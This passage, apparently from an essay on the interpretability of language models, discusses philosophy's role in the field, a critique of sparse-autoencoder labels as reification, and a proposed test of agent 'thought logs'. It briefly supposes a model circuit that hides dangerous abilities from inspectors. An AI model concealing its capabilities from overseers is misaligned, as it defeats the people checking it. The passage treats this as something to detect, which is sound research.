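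Ethics is another example. Researchers might find three circuits that make a model hold back information. One makes it hide dangerous abilities from inspectors, another makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures, and the third makes it send people with chest pain to a hospital instead of offering a diagnosis. A detector for "deception" might flag all three, though only the first should be removed. Williams and colleagues recommend joint supervision of students, philosophers in residence at laboratories, and workshops at machine-learning conferences. They admit that most interpretability research makes little use of philosophy, and that many philosophers don't yet know enough about the technical work.

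The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* (2026) is much less hopeful about the field they would be joining. Pope Leo XIV had called in an encyclical for more interpretability research, and the essay replies that researchers at different laboratories don't agree on what internal representations are or how to find them. It accuses the field of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Early intelligence researchers summarised the correlations between people's test scores as a single number, *g*, and then treated *g* as the cause of the scores. The essay argues that sparse autoencoders are a modern version of the same method, and that having language models write the labels makes it worse. In one example, the phrase "Homer takes us on an epic journey" had the label "numeric values and related words".

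This is a serious warning for anyone building a thought log. Readers can often spot a bad label on a latent, but they will tend to believe a log because it consists of fluent sentences about goals and reasons. The comparison with *g* is less fair to the best experiments. Intelligence researchers couldn't raise one person's *g* by a known amount and see which answers changed, but researchers did the equivalent with Othello-GPT by changing single discs on its internal board.

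Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If the conjecture is false for some of what a model does, parts of its log would have to stay blank or contain sentences that only roughly describe what the model is doing.

Researchers could test a log with an experiment like the one on the Othello board. They would alter the state behind a single entry, such as the agent's goal of sparing the backups, and ask people who had seen only the log to predict what the agent would do next in several situations. Another group would make the same predictions from the agent's written reasoning. If the first group's predictions were no more accurate, the log would add little to the written reasoning.
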